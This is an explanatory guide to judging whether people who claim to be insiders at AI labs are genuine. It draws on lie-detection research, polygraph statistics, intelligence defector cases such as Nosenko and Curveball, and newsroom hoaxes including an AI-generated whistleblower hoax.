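In experiments, people have done poorly at judging honesty in person or on video, though many would want to see a claimant one of these ways before trusting them. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. The judges were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

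So they believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If that ratio applied to the newsroom's claimants, seeming honest would raise a claimant's chance of being genuine from 2% to 2.3%.

Seeing the speaker's face hardly helped. People who watched video without sound scored 50.5% at telling lies from truths, and people who could both see and hear the speaker scored 54%. In experiments that gave the same statements to both groups, police officers, judges, auditors and other supposed experts did no better than everyone else. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies and found no significant link between accuracy and either confidence or experience, so a veteran reporter's certainty is not much use either.

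Judging by demeanour may also work against real whistleblowers, since an employee who is risking a career has a very strong motive to be believed. When speakers had a strong motive to be believed, viewers of silent video judged them truthful 47% of the time, compared with 54% for other speakers. Bond and DePaulo concluded that people with such a motive look deceptive whether or not they are lying.

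Bond and DePaulo answer the long-standing objection that laboratory lies are trivial by noting that studies of serious deceptions, including murderers' lies and lies to lovers, gave similar results. They are more worried that the experiments left out the way people usually discover lies. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and the judges had to decide on the spot. When people describe how they discovered a lie in real life, they usually say it took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or a third party. A recipient can usually take that time to check a whistleblower's claim.

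In *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 246 people each judged eight personal stories, half of them invented. They believed 59% of the true stories and 62% of the false ones, so their belief was no evidence that a story was true. Whether they watched, listened or read a transcript made no significant difference. Participants who knew more about which verbal cues are valid rated true stories as slightly more credible, but were no better at judging the invented ones.

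Structured methods that score what a person says do better, sometimes averaging about 70% accuracy, as Bogaard and colleagues note. If a method correctly identified 70% of truths and 70% of lies, a favourable result would have a ratio of 2.3 and raise the probability that the newsroom's claimant is genuine from 2% to 4.5%.

Using a chatbot to judge who is lying has not solved the problem so far. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that is now well out of date. Its best score was 57.7%. On a set of interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, its score fell to 15.9% when the mix of liars and truth-tellers was realistic. A current model might do much better, but a recipient would need to see it tested on a realistic mix.

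### What a polygraph adds

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical screening of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning the test would rank a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truth-teller 90% of the time. The examiner can set the pass mark to catch most spies or to clear most loyal employees.

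| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |

At the first setting, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 5, far higher than that of any judgement based on demeanour. About 200 loyal employees still fail for every spy who does, because the prior odds that an employee was a spy were 1 to 999.

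The National Research Council committee thought an accuracy index of 0.90 was more than anyone could expect in practice. It found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data, nearly all from studies of a specific incident such as a mock theft, and expected screening with vague questions to be less accurate. Deliberate countermeasures could reduce accuracy further. Truthful people who know they are under suspicion can also react like liars.

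Supporters of the polygraph have since argued that newer research shows the most common kind of test is at least 90% accurate, according to *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), an update of the report. Even if the test were right about 90% of liars and 90% of truth-tellers, an employee who failed it in the committee's example would have only a 0.9% chance of being a spy.

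The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories the committee had studied, cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Other agencies still rely on polygraphs, including to find journalists' sources. Loving (2026) reported on one such case in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, and CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* adds that those tested included some of the highest-ranking officers in the US military. If exactly one of 50 people had leaked, a test at the first setting in the table would be expected to fail about eight innocent people, and each person who failed would have about a 9% chance of being the leaker.

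Software that reads faces and voices has not replaced the polygraph. After *Defense News* asked about slides describing AI tools for estimating trustworthiness, the Pentagon's vetting agency replied that its polygraph research did not involve generative AI, micro-expressions or vocal analysis, according to *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). The agency did not address other models in the slides for detecting "deceptive speech" patterns.

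A newsroom probably doesn't own a polygraph, and a frightened employee probably wouldn't agree to take the test. With the committee's generous figures, a pass at the first setting would have a likelihood ratio of about 4 and would raise the probability that the newsroom's claimant is genuine from 2% to 8%.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 8% is enough depends on what the recipient plans to do. In terms of odds, the rule for weighing the two errors is to act when the odds that the claimant is genuine exceed *F*/*R*, where *F* is the harm from acting on a false insider and *R* is the harm from turning away a real one. The ratios below are again invented. The last column gives the combined likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach if the prior odds are 1 to 49.

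| Act | *F*/*R* | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying | 1/99 | 1% | None: 2% is already enough |
| Investigating for two days | 1/19 | 5% | 2.6 |
| Opening a formal inspection | 1/3 | 25% | 16 |
| Publishing an accusation that rests on the claimant's word | 4 | 80% | 196 |

Today's badge has a ratio of 1.33, which justifies only a reply. The badge and the harder test together have a ratio of about 67, which is enough for an inspection but not for publication. Publication would need another independent item with a ratio of about 3, and even then the accusation itself would still need support.

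Replying to a claimed whistleblower is low-risk only if the recipient is careful. The hackers who impersonated a former White House official sent their malicious link after the target had replied. A recipient can reply without opening files or revealing what they already know, and can use that first reply to ask for something they can check.

The National Research Council gave agencies similar advice about the polygraph. If they used it for screening at all, they should treat a failed test as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as the basis for action against an employee.

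### What if nobody knows the base rate?

The figure of 4 in 200 could be badly wrong because there is no count of genuine lab insiders, so it is fair to object to quoting 58% as though it were a measurement. The useful response is to rerun the example with other starting figures and see which decisions change.

| Genuine share of claimants | With a badge that was hard to forge | With today's badge | With today's badge and the harder test |
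|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 2% | 45% | 2.6% | 58% |
| 10% | 82% | 13% | 88% |
| 30% | 94% | 36% | 97% |
| 50% | 98% | 57% | 99% |

Today's badge barely changes the probability in any row. With a likelihood ratio of 1.33, it can raise the probability by at most about seven percentage points, so a recipient can discount it without knowing the base rate.

The decision to publish does depend on the base rate. For a claimant who has shown a badge and passed the test, the 80% threshold requires a starting probability of about 6%, or one in 18. An editor only needs to judge whether the starting probability is higher than that, not estimate it exactly. The answer may differ between channels, because someone introduced by a former colleague at the lab is more likely to be genuine than someone who fills in a public web form.

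Errors in the likelihood ratios can distort the result as much and are easier to overlook. If 5% of impostors can pass the harder test instead of 1%, the 58% falls to 21%. That pass rate tends to rise once impostors learn the question. A newsroom can get a rough estimate by asking a few colleagues to spend a day trying to beat its checks, although a handful of failed attempts are too few to distinguish a 1% pass rate from a 5% one.

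## How do intelligence services test defectors?

Professional opponents have tried to get past intelligence services' checks for decades, and some of the results are now public. A newsroom can learn a little about its checks by asking colleagues to try the same thing.

A stranger who offers secrets to a foreign service may be a genuine defector, a dangle or a fabricator. A dangle is a false volunteer whom an opponent sends to mislead, entrap or study the service. A fabricator has no opponent behind them and invents information for money, asylum or attention. Dangles often bring true information, because the opponent can supply it, so checking their facts may only make them look more credible. Fabricators lack that help and are more likely to get details wrong.

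Methods differ between services, but officers broadly work through the same questions:

1. Who is this? Officers compare the volunteer's face, papers and fingerprints with visa photographs, diplomatic lists and the memories of earlier defectors.
2. Could someone in that job have known this? They ask where the volunteer worked, who else saw the document and why.
3. Does the life story hold up? Debriefers go through schools, postings, bosses and pay, and return to the same ground weeks later in a different order. They check the answers against any records they hold.
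4. Can the volunteer answer questions whose answers the service already knows? Debriefers mix these in with real questions.
5. Does the volunteer offer anything new that the service can check, such as the location of a hidden microphone?
6. Is somebody else directing the volunteer? Officers look at how the volunteer got away, what they ask about and who would gain if the service believed them. Some also use a polygraph here, despite its error rate.

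A service can catch bluffers by asking questions it already knows the answers to, but an opponent can brief a fake defector on whatever it thinks the service knows. New information is better evidence of good faith, but only if revealing it actually harms the opponent.

### Yuri Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, first approached the CIA in June 1962, while he was in Geneva with a Soviet disarmament delegation. He said he had squandered official money and needed to replace it. He sold some information and went home. In January 1964 he returned to Geneva and told his CIA contacts that Moscow had recalled him by telegram, so he had to defect at once. He also said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before he shot President Kennedy, and that the KGB had thought Oswald unstable and had never used him.

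He was who he said he was, the son of a former Soviet minister, but he lied about his career. He claimed to be a lieutenant colonel and carried a KGB travel order that gave him that rank, then admitted to being a captain. He also admitted that he had invented the recall telegram so that the CIA would take him. He said he had been deputy chief of the KGB section that worked against the US embassy in Moscow, but interrogators thought he knew too little about it.

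The CIA was already expecting a plant. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, had warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. He also believed that the KGB had a spy inside the CIA. He thought Nosenko was a false defector, and James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, agreed. Tennent Bagley, who had met Nosenko in 1962 and at first believed him, came to agree too.

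In April 1964 CIA officers gave Nosenko a polygraph test and told him he had failed, which they had planned to do regardless of the result. They locked him in an attic, and the next year they moved him to a concrete cell built for him at a CIA training site. His confinement lasted 1,277 days, and he never confessed to being a plant. John Hart, a retired officer who spoke for the CIA at a congressional hearing in 1978, said that interrogators had questioned Nosenko on only 292 of those days.

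Suspicion also affected how officers judged his information. A CIA memo of March 1964 said the information was so meagre that this alone cast doubt on him. A later internal review found the memo's claims incorrect. It added that nobody had consulted the three people in the clandestine service who had the background to make that judgement.

In 1967 the CIA's leaders gave the case to Bruce Solie of the agency's Office of Security, who questioned Nosenko again in a friendlier way and checked his statements one by one. Solie concluded in October 1968 that Nosenko was genuine, and the CIA hired him as a consultant the following year.

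The dispute had also harmed the CIA's intelligence work. A CIA study of the theory of a vast Soviet deception, which some staff called the "Monster Plot", describes a report by the agency's inspector general from the same month. The inspector general blamed the Soviet division's poor performance between 1964 and 1967 on its preoccupation with Nosenko, and noted the division's reputation for excessive pessimism. Leonard McCoy, a CIA officer, had complained in 1966 that the case was having a "morbid effect" on collecting intelligence about the USSR.

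### Heuer's five approaches

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who later became known for his work on the psychology of analysis, sorted the arguments about Nosenko in "Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment", a 1987 article for the agency's journal. By 1975, he feared that his own position on Nosenko would stop him from advancing further in operations, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*.

Some officers asked what the KGB could gain by sending Nosenko. They easily found possible motives, such as discrediting Golitsyn, protecting a spy in the CIA or clearing Moscow of Kennedy's murder, and these suggested he was a plant. But an imaginative analyst can find a motive for almost any deception, and a motive does not show that the KGB acted on it. The Kennedy motive also fitted the dates badly, because Nosenko had first approached the CIA 17 months before the assassination.

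Bagley and his colleagues relied heavily on the many anomalies and inconsistencies in Nosenko's case, and they too concluded that he was a plant. The weakness of this method is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often plants make such errors than genuine defectors do. Genuine defectors also inflate their rank, hide embarrassments and forget dates, and Nosenko had been drinking before some of the early meetings. To know how much his false rank proved, the CIA needed to know how often genuine defectors told similar lies. A plant with a carefully rehearsed story might even make fewer mistakes. Anomalies justify looking harder at a source, but they cannot show on their own why the source got something wrong.

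In a litmus test, a service compares a new source with one it already trusts. Nosenko failed when officers compared him with Golitsyn, but that result was only as reliable as Golitsyn, who had predicted false defectors and stood to lose influence if a rival proved genuine. Later sources from the KGB described Nosenko as a real traitor, so he passed when compared with them. Anyone who believed Moscow had sent Nosenko could answer that it controlled those sources too, and the test could not then settle whether he was genuine.

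One test compares what a source gives away with what an opponent would willingly sacrifice for a deception. Nosenko helped the Americans find dozens of microphones in their Moscow embassy. He also provided a lead to Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant who had let the KGB copy documents from a military courier vault near Paris. This seemed more than the KGB would sacrifice, so the test favoured Nosenko. Bagley replied that the best items had already lost their value or that Golitsyn had given them away first. Services do sometimes sacrifice a great deal. From 1959 the FBI used an army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, as bait for Soviet military intelligence, and over about two decades he handed over thousands of pages of real documents.

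In the predictive test, investigators work out what should happen later if a theory is true. If Nosenko was part of a large plot to protect a spy in the CIA, investigators should eventually have found the spy, and some later defector should have known about the operation. By 1987 neither had happened, which suggested Nosenko was genuine. The test is slow, though, and people can rescue a theory by enlarging it every time a prediction fails. It works best when both sides write down in advance what would change their minds.

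Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine, which has been the CIA's official position since 1968. Nosenko could be a genuine defector without everything he said being true. In 1979, the congressional committee that reinvestigated Kennedy's murder decided that he had lied about Oswald, but it did not settle whether he was a real defector.

Several officers who had worked on the case never accepted the verdict. Bagley argued against it until he died in 2014, including in his 2007 book *Spy Wars*, and his arguments still have supporters. He thought that Nosenko's stories about how the KGB had caught two CIA spies, Pyotr Popov and Oleg Penkovsky, were meant to hide that someone in the West had betrayed them. Nosenko's defenders doubted that the KGB would put one of its own staff officers, who knew real secrets, into American hands. The two camps agreed that many of his statements were false, but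 disagreed over whether a man would tell such lies for his own reasons.

If Moscow had sent Nosenko, clearer evidence of it would probably have emerged by now from the many KGB officers who changed sides later and the archives that became partly accessible after 1991. Still, the arguments against him had some merit, and some of the discrepancies remain hard to explain.

### Turning away Adolf Tolkachev

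Adolf Tolkachev was an engineer at a radar design institute in Moscow. In January 1977 he approached a car with American diplomatic plates at a petrol station and left a note asking for a meeting. The driver happened to be the head of the CIA's Moscow station. CIA headquarters told the station not to reply.

Tolkachev kept trying over the next year, and the CIA ignored him several more times. It was cautious because the KGB used dangles to identify and expel CIA officers, and because a scandal would have embarrassed a new American president. Older habits of suspicion also played a part. A review of Hoffman's *The billion dollar spy*, a history of the case, notes that Angleton's "long shadow" was still hampering the CIA in the Soviet Union.

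Tolkachev eventually offered better evidence by writing out technical details of Soviet aircraft radar, which American specialists could assess and the KGB would have been reluctant to release. To identify himself cautiously, he gave the Americans all but the last two digits of his home telephone number, then stood at a bus stop at an agreed time holding pieces of plywood showing the missing digits. An officer could drive past and complete the number without speaking to him.

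The CIA finally responded to Tolkachev in 1978, and he gave it highly valuable intelligence on Soviet military research for more than seven years, according to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003). The KGB arrested him in 1985 after a former CIA trainee betrayed him, and the Soviet authorities executed him the next year.

If he had given up after his third attempt, the files would have recorded another suspected provocation that the station had sensibly avoided.

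### Believing Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) distributed almost 100 reports from him. They became the main basis for a US intelligence estimate in October 2002, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used the claims at the United Nations in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

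Curveball had invented the mobile weapons laboratories, probably to secure asylum, and the CIA found no evidence that anyone had directed him.

The Germans refused to let US analysts question him, saying he would not speak to Americans and knew no English. One American official who met him in May 2000, for a medical check related to the accident, noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. By early 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him.

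Nobody on the American side took responsibility for checking who he was. The DIA's human intelligence service thought its job was to pass on information and that analysts should validate it. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent, technically possible and plausible for someone with the access he claimed, not whether he had that access. Contractors confirmed that the laboratory design would work, but he could have invented a workable design.

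At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA manager who objected to using Curveball argued that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to a particular place, and that he could have taken other details from public sources. The leading analyst on the case, who prevailed, replied that Curveball's information was detailed and technically accurate, and that another source had confirmed it.

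The three other sources that analysts cited as support were weak. Each had provided a single report, and one later retracted his statements. The DIA had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but failed to withdraw his report, so analysts began using it again within months and it ended up in Powell's speech. The October estimate referred to multiple sources, which hid how much depended on one man. It also called him "credible". Analysts apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a reader would naturally have taken the word as a judgement of the person.

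In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route that the mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts dismissed this, suggesting that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them. Analysts had used the same reasoning against Nosenko. Analysts who assume an opponent is cunning enough can dismiss almost any inconvenient fact as deception, whether they distrust a source or want to believe one.

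After the invasion, ordinary checks discredited his story. His supervisors said his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew all his reports two months later, and in 2011 he publicly admitted lying.

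American officers could hardly have interviewed Curveball's Baghdad supervisors in 2002, but they could have put much less weight on him. There was evidence that information from Iraqi émigrés was usually unreliable. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* quotes a former DIA official who had helped question about 50 of them in Germany as saying of their information, "Most of it was garbage."

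### The Cuban double agents

In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected in Vienna. He told the CIA that nearly all its Cuban agents were really working for Havana. Within weeks Cuban television showed secretly recorded film of CIA officers leaving packages for their supposed agents, and more than two dozen of the double agents appeared in public to describe their work. Some had passed CIA polygraph tests.

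Comparing one agent's reports with another's would have been falsely reassuring, because the same service in Havana controlled both agents and could make their reports agree. Suppose an analyst thought that each of 20 agents had a one-in-ten chance of being a double. If those risks were independent, the chance that all 20 were doubles would be one in 10²⁰, small enough to ignore. But if the risk came from a single opponent that had learned to beat the CIA's tests and did so every time, the chance would be one in ten.

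Someone outside the network exposed the deception by describing it. The same agents could have sent many more reports, all consistent with each other, for years.

### Grading the source and the information separately

During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed a way to keep judgements about a person apart from judgements about a report. NATO still uses a version of this Admiralty system. The letter describes the source and the number describes the information. The US Army's wording, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, is close to this:

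| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the grader lacks the information to decide, so they are not the lowest grades, though a hurried reader may easily take F for worse than E. An E1 report comes from a known liar, but independent sources confirm it, while a B5 report comes from a good source who is probably wrong this time.

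The rules require the two grades to be assigned independently, but people find this hard in practice. Icard, who has proposed a formal procedure for combining the grades, cites 1968 research in which officers treated the two scales as strongly correlated. In 1975 US Army research, officers compared 100 pairs of reports with different grades and chose the report in each pair that they thought was more likely to be true. They gave the number more weight than the letter.

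Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information quality*, asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to judge the accuracy, informativeness and likely usefulness of information with different combinations of a letter grade for the source's reliability and a number grade for the information's credibility. Participants repeated their judgments so the researchers could check their consistency. They were more consistent when both grades were high or both were low than when one was high and the other low. In the second experiment, the less consistent participants also did worse on a test of resisting answers that seem obvious but are wrong. Ratings of trustworthiness depended more on the letter than on the number.

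Mixed grades are common with AI whistleblowers. Someone who writes to a reporter for the first time gets an F, however impressive the message. An unconfirmed allegation that is plausible and fits other evidence might get a 2 or a 3. A reporter with an F3 should look for more evidence rather than average the two grades into a vague feeling that the story is fairly good.

Another weakness of the letter is that it mostly records past performance. A double agent can earn a B by delivering accurate but harmless reports for years while under an opponent's control. Recipients who use the system should therefore note separately what they know about whether someone else is directing the source.

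### When validation becomes a formality

The FBI vets its informants through a process it calls "validation", which is meant to confirm that their information is accurate, authentic, reliable and free from undisclosed influence. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2019) audited the process and found serious weaknesses. The number of headquarters staff working on validation fell from 213 in February 2010 to 29 in March 2019. Nearly half of the sources the FBI had used for more than five consecutive years were waiting for a review.

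Several analysts told the auditors they had instructions to report facts without drawing conclusions. One analyst could recommend a polygraph test to an agent by phone but not in writing. Officials said field offices did not want negative material in a source's file because defence lawyers might obtain it, and because some prosecutors would not call a witness whose file contained it. The next agent to work with the source could therefore miss the warning.

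Under a process introduced in 2017, field offices chose which important sources headquarters would examine. Some officials suspected the offices of holding back problem sources, but the auditors did not test this. By September 2018, field offices had reviewed 718 sources and dropped 39. Headquarters agreed with every decision to keep the other 679, so its agreement added no evidence that those sources were sound.

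A separate committee of FBI and Justice Department officials was more demanding. It made 414 decisions on long-term sources between February 2016 and November 2018, and in about a third of them it ended the source's use or attached conditions, questions or recommendations. In one case it told the FBI to stop using a source who was a child sex offender. The committee reviewed a different group of sources, so the rates are not directly comparable, but its record suggests a review by people who do not depend on the source can find real problems.

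Long service can make a source seem safe. Alexander Smirnov had been an FBI informant for about ten years when he told his handler in 2020 that executives at a Ukrainian energy company had admitted bribing Joe Biden. Prosecutors later compared the story with his messages and travel records and charged him with inventing it. He pleaded guilty in December 2024.

### What carries over to AI labs

Recipients of claims about AI labs cannot detain anyone, and journalists and researchers cannot compel anyone to answer. Nosenko's case suggests that the power to detain would help them little. More than three years of confinement produced no confession and no agreement about him, and Solie's patient questioning and checking of individual statements did far more to settle the matter. A claimant's freedom to stop replying at any time is a harder problem. A long interrogation about schools and former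 managers may drive away a frightened employee, so recipients should begin with the few questions whose answers would most change their decision.

They also hold few secret records. The CIA could compare Nosenko's answers with files from other defectors, while a reporter may have only old notes, public documents and some former employees willing to talk. A reporter can still use these to ask a few questions with known answers, such as which team owned a project before a reorganisation. Outside evaluators who have worked inside a lab know more, but confidentiality agreements may limit how they use that knowledge.

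Judging a source by how much the disclosures would hurt whoever might have sent them works fairly well against pranksters and short sellers, who seldom have true secrets to give away. It works much less well if the lab itself planted the source, because the lab can supply real documents and choose harmless ones. It is also weak against a state that has hacked the lab, since the state loses little by giving away stolen secrets. Newsroom stings, in which activists pose as sources to embarrass a reporter, are the civilian version of a dangle, the intelligence term for a planted source.

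Curveball's case is the most relevant warning for anyone who receives a claim through a lawyer, an advocacy group or another journalist. Each person in the chain may assume that someone else has checked the claimant. The recipient should ask who has met the claimant, what that person verified and how. A detailed and technically sound account is no substitute for establishing that the claimant had access. When a source turns out to be false, the newsroom or agency needs to find every earlier story and file that relied on them, which the DIA failed to do.

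A single organisation may be running several claimants from one lab, as happened with the Cuban agents, so an editor should ask whether they all came through the same intermediary.

Someone other than the reporter or researcher who found the claimant should review the evidence, because the finder wants the story to be true, much as an FBI agent wants to keep a productive informant. The reviewer should record any doubts as well as the conclusion. Keeping such records gives the recipient a problem similar to the FBI's with defence lawyers, because a detailed file on a claimant's job, team and access is what a lab's lawyers would most like to obtain.

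The duty to protect a source limits which checks are safe to make. A single call to the lab's personnel office to confirm a job title could identify the source. A government can give a defector a new name, a home and a pension, as the CIA eventually did for Nosenko, but a reporter or a small research group can offer nothing comparable to an employee who loses a career.

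## How do newsrooms catch false sources?

Reporters mostly catch false sources with ordinary checks, such as searching for a name, calling an employer, showing a document to an expert and asking who else can confirm the story. In January 2026 the technology journalist Casey Newton tried several of these on the man who claimed to work for a food-delivery company. Newton's account in Platformer, *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, is frank about how close he came to believing the man.

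### The food-delivery hoax

The story began with a post on the discussion site Reddit from a new account called Trowaway_whistleblow. The poster said he was a software engineer about to quit a delivery company he did not name. He alleged that the company slowed standard deliveries so priority orders would look faster, and that it gave drivers a "desperation score". He said drivers who accepted every badly paid job late at night got a high score, and that the system then hid the better-paid jobs from them. The post received more than 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and more than 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*.

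Newton messaged the author and gave him a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The man replied nine minutes later. He said most other news organisations had wanted more personal information than he would risk sharing, and he offered a photo of his Uber Eats staff badge with the name blurred. The badge looked plausible, but Newton asked for more evidence.

The next morning the man sent an 18-page paper about a system called "AllocNet-T", dated October 2024 and marked confidential on every page. It was full of charts, diagrams and formulas, and Newton admits it fooled him. He had read plenty of AI papers that looked like it, he lacked the technical knowledge to see that this one was nonsense, and he wanted a scoop. In hindsight the paper was too convenient, because it supported every allegation in the Reddit post, including some about evading regulators that had no place in a description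 of system architecture. Near the end, it proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying and arguments and adjusting their pay offers accordingly.

The man then said that other reporters had the paper too, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand it. "Not really," the man replied. Newton, now suspicious, went back to the badge. He uploaded it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which can detect SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put in the images they make. According to Gemini, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the man said goodbye, and deleted his Signal account a few hours later.

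Newton also showed the paper to a former engineer at a ride-hailing company, though he does not say whether this was before or after the man disappeared. The engineer said that such companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, and that they do not write down plans to exploit workers and evade regulators.

| Check | Result | How a better impostor could pass |
|---|---|---|
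| Ask for proof of employment | The fake badge passed | The same way |
| Ask for documents | The fake paper passed at first | With a shorter paper on one subject |
| Ask for a colleague | He could not name one | With an accomplice or another false account |
| Look for a watermark | Google AI had made or edited the badge | With an image tool whose watermark Gemini cannot read |
| Ask for a name and profile | He left | With a real employee's name and profile |
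| Ask a former engineer to read the paper | The engineer found mistakes | With real internal documents to imitate |

Newton was lucky that the watermark gave him proof. The hoaxer happened to use a Google tool, and Google had added the watermark check to the Gemini app only on 20 November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*).

The engineer's reading would have worked whatever tool the man had used. It is probably the hardest of these checks to beat, because an impostor needs inside knowledge to write something a former insider would find ordinary. But the engineer relied on a generalisation about what companies put in writing, and some of what they write down is remarkable. Uber itself once had a secret tool for avoiding regulators.

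Newton also counted the man's spelling mistakes as a warning, because the original post had none. But an honest employee could have polished the post with a chatbot and then typed hurried replies, so the mistakes were weak evidence.

Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some other outlets gave the allegations credibility before several journalists exposed the hoax with the help of AI detectors and communications with Uber.

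### The Washington Post and a false accuser

In 2017 *The Washington Post* exposed a sting in which a false source met its reporters face to face. On 9 November the paper had published allegations that Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for a US Senate seat in Alabama, once initiated a sexual encounter with a 14-year-old girl. Early the next morning Beth Reinhard, one of the reporters, received an email from a "Lindsay James" who hinted that she knew something about Moore and needed protection. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the Post's own account of what followed as *Woman approached Washington Post with false tale about Roy Moore* (2017).

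When the woman suggested meeting in New York, Reinhard said she needed to know more about her first. The woman then gave her real name, Jaime Phillips. At their meeting in Virginia, Phillips said that Moore had made her pregnant in 1992, when she was 15, and had driven her to Mississippi for an abortion. She repeatedly asked Reinhard to guarantee that her story would make Moore lose the election. Reinhard refused, explained that the paper would have to check her claims, and asked for documents.

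Back at the office, the paper found problems with Phillips's story. She had said she lived in Alabama for only one summer, but her mobile number had an Alabama area code. That was weak evidence, but the lender where she claimed to work also said it had no employee of that name. Then Alice Crites, a researcher at the paper, found a fundraising page on which a Jaime Phillips announced that she was moving to New York for a job in the "conservative media movement". The name is fairly common, but one of the page's two donors had the same name as Phillips's daughter.

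Another reporter, Stephanie McCrummen, met Phillips that afternoon while the paper's videographers sat unnoticed at the next table. Phillips showed her a Georgia driving licence. McCrummen produced a copy of the fundraising page and told Phillips the paper was recording. Phillips said the job, at the conservative news site Daily Caller, had fallen through, and she named a woman who she said had interviewed her. The site's executive editor later said nobody by that name worked there. The following Monday, reporters saw Phillips walk into the offices of Project Veritas, a group that uses false identities and hidden cameras to embarrass journalists.

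Nobody disputed that the driving licence was hers, but it didn't corroborate her story. Her real name helped the reporters because it led them to the fundraising page. An operative with a clean alias, and an accomplice to answer the phone at her supposed employer, would have passed both checks. Such an operative might still have given herself away by trying to draw out the reporters' opinions, which were presumably what she had come to record.

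The call to the employer was a safe check only because the lender, unlike an accused AI lab, had no stake in the allegation.

### CBS and the Killian memos

On 8 September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast a story about memos that it attributed to Jerry Killian, a dead Texas Air National Guard officer who had commanded George W. Bush. The memos suggested that Bush, who was running for re-election as president at the time of the broadcast, had disobeyed an order to take a medical examination and that Killian's superiors wanted a favourable report on him anyway. Within hours, bloggers argued that the typeface looked like it came from a modern word processor. CBS defended the story for 12 days before saying it could not prove that the memos were authentic.

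CBS commissioned an independent panel led by Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a retired head of the Associated Press. *Background on Document Authentication*, an appendix to the panel's 2005 report, lists the usual ways to authenticate a document. The best witness is normally its author, but a secretary, editor or co-author may also know how it was produced. If no such witness is available, people who have held the document may be able to establish a chain of custody by tracing it, without gaps, to the file it came from. When none of this is possible, newsrooms and courts usually turn to forensic examiners.

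Killian had died in 1984, and CBS found nobody who had helped him write the memos. Its source was Bill Burkett, a retired Guard officer and a critic of Bush. Burkett first said a fellow guardsman had given him the papers. After the broadcast he admitted this was untrue and named a woman CBS could not find. The network therefore depended entirely on its document examiners, who had only copies. An examiner cannot analyse the original's ink or paper from a copy, and may miss an alteration made before the copying.

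CBS consulted four document examiners in the days before the broadcast, and the panel found that none had clearly authenticated any of the memos. Two had raised doubts. Marcel Matley, whom the programme relied on most, had given an opinion about a signature, which could not establish that the text above it was genuine. Emily Will, another of the four, told the panel that examiners very rarely find a document authentic. More often they make the much weaker finding that they see no sign of forgery.

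The appendix recommends hiring four or five examiners from rival schools of thought and not telling any of them what the others are doing. If they disagree, or agree with different degrees of confidence, the newsroom should bring them together. If they still cannot agree, it should not call the document authentic.

CBS staff thought they had other support. They read the memos over the phone to Bobby Hodges, Killian's former superior, and took his response as confirmation. Hodges later said he had assumed the memos were handwritten, and he rejected them once he saw them. CBS staff also gave copies to the White House on the morning of the broadcast and were reassured when officials did not dispute them. But the officials had no obvious way of knowing what Killian, who was dead, had kept in his private files.

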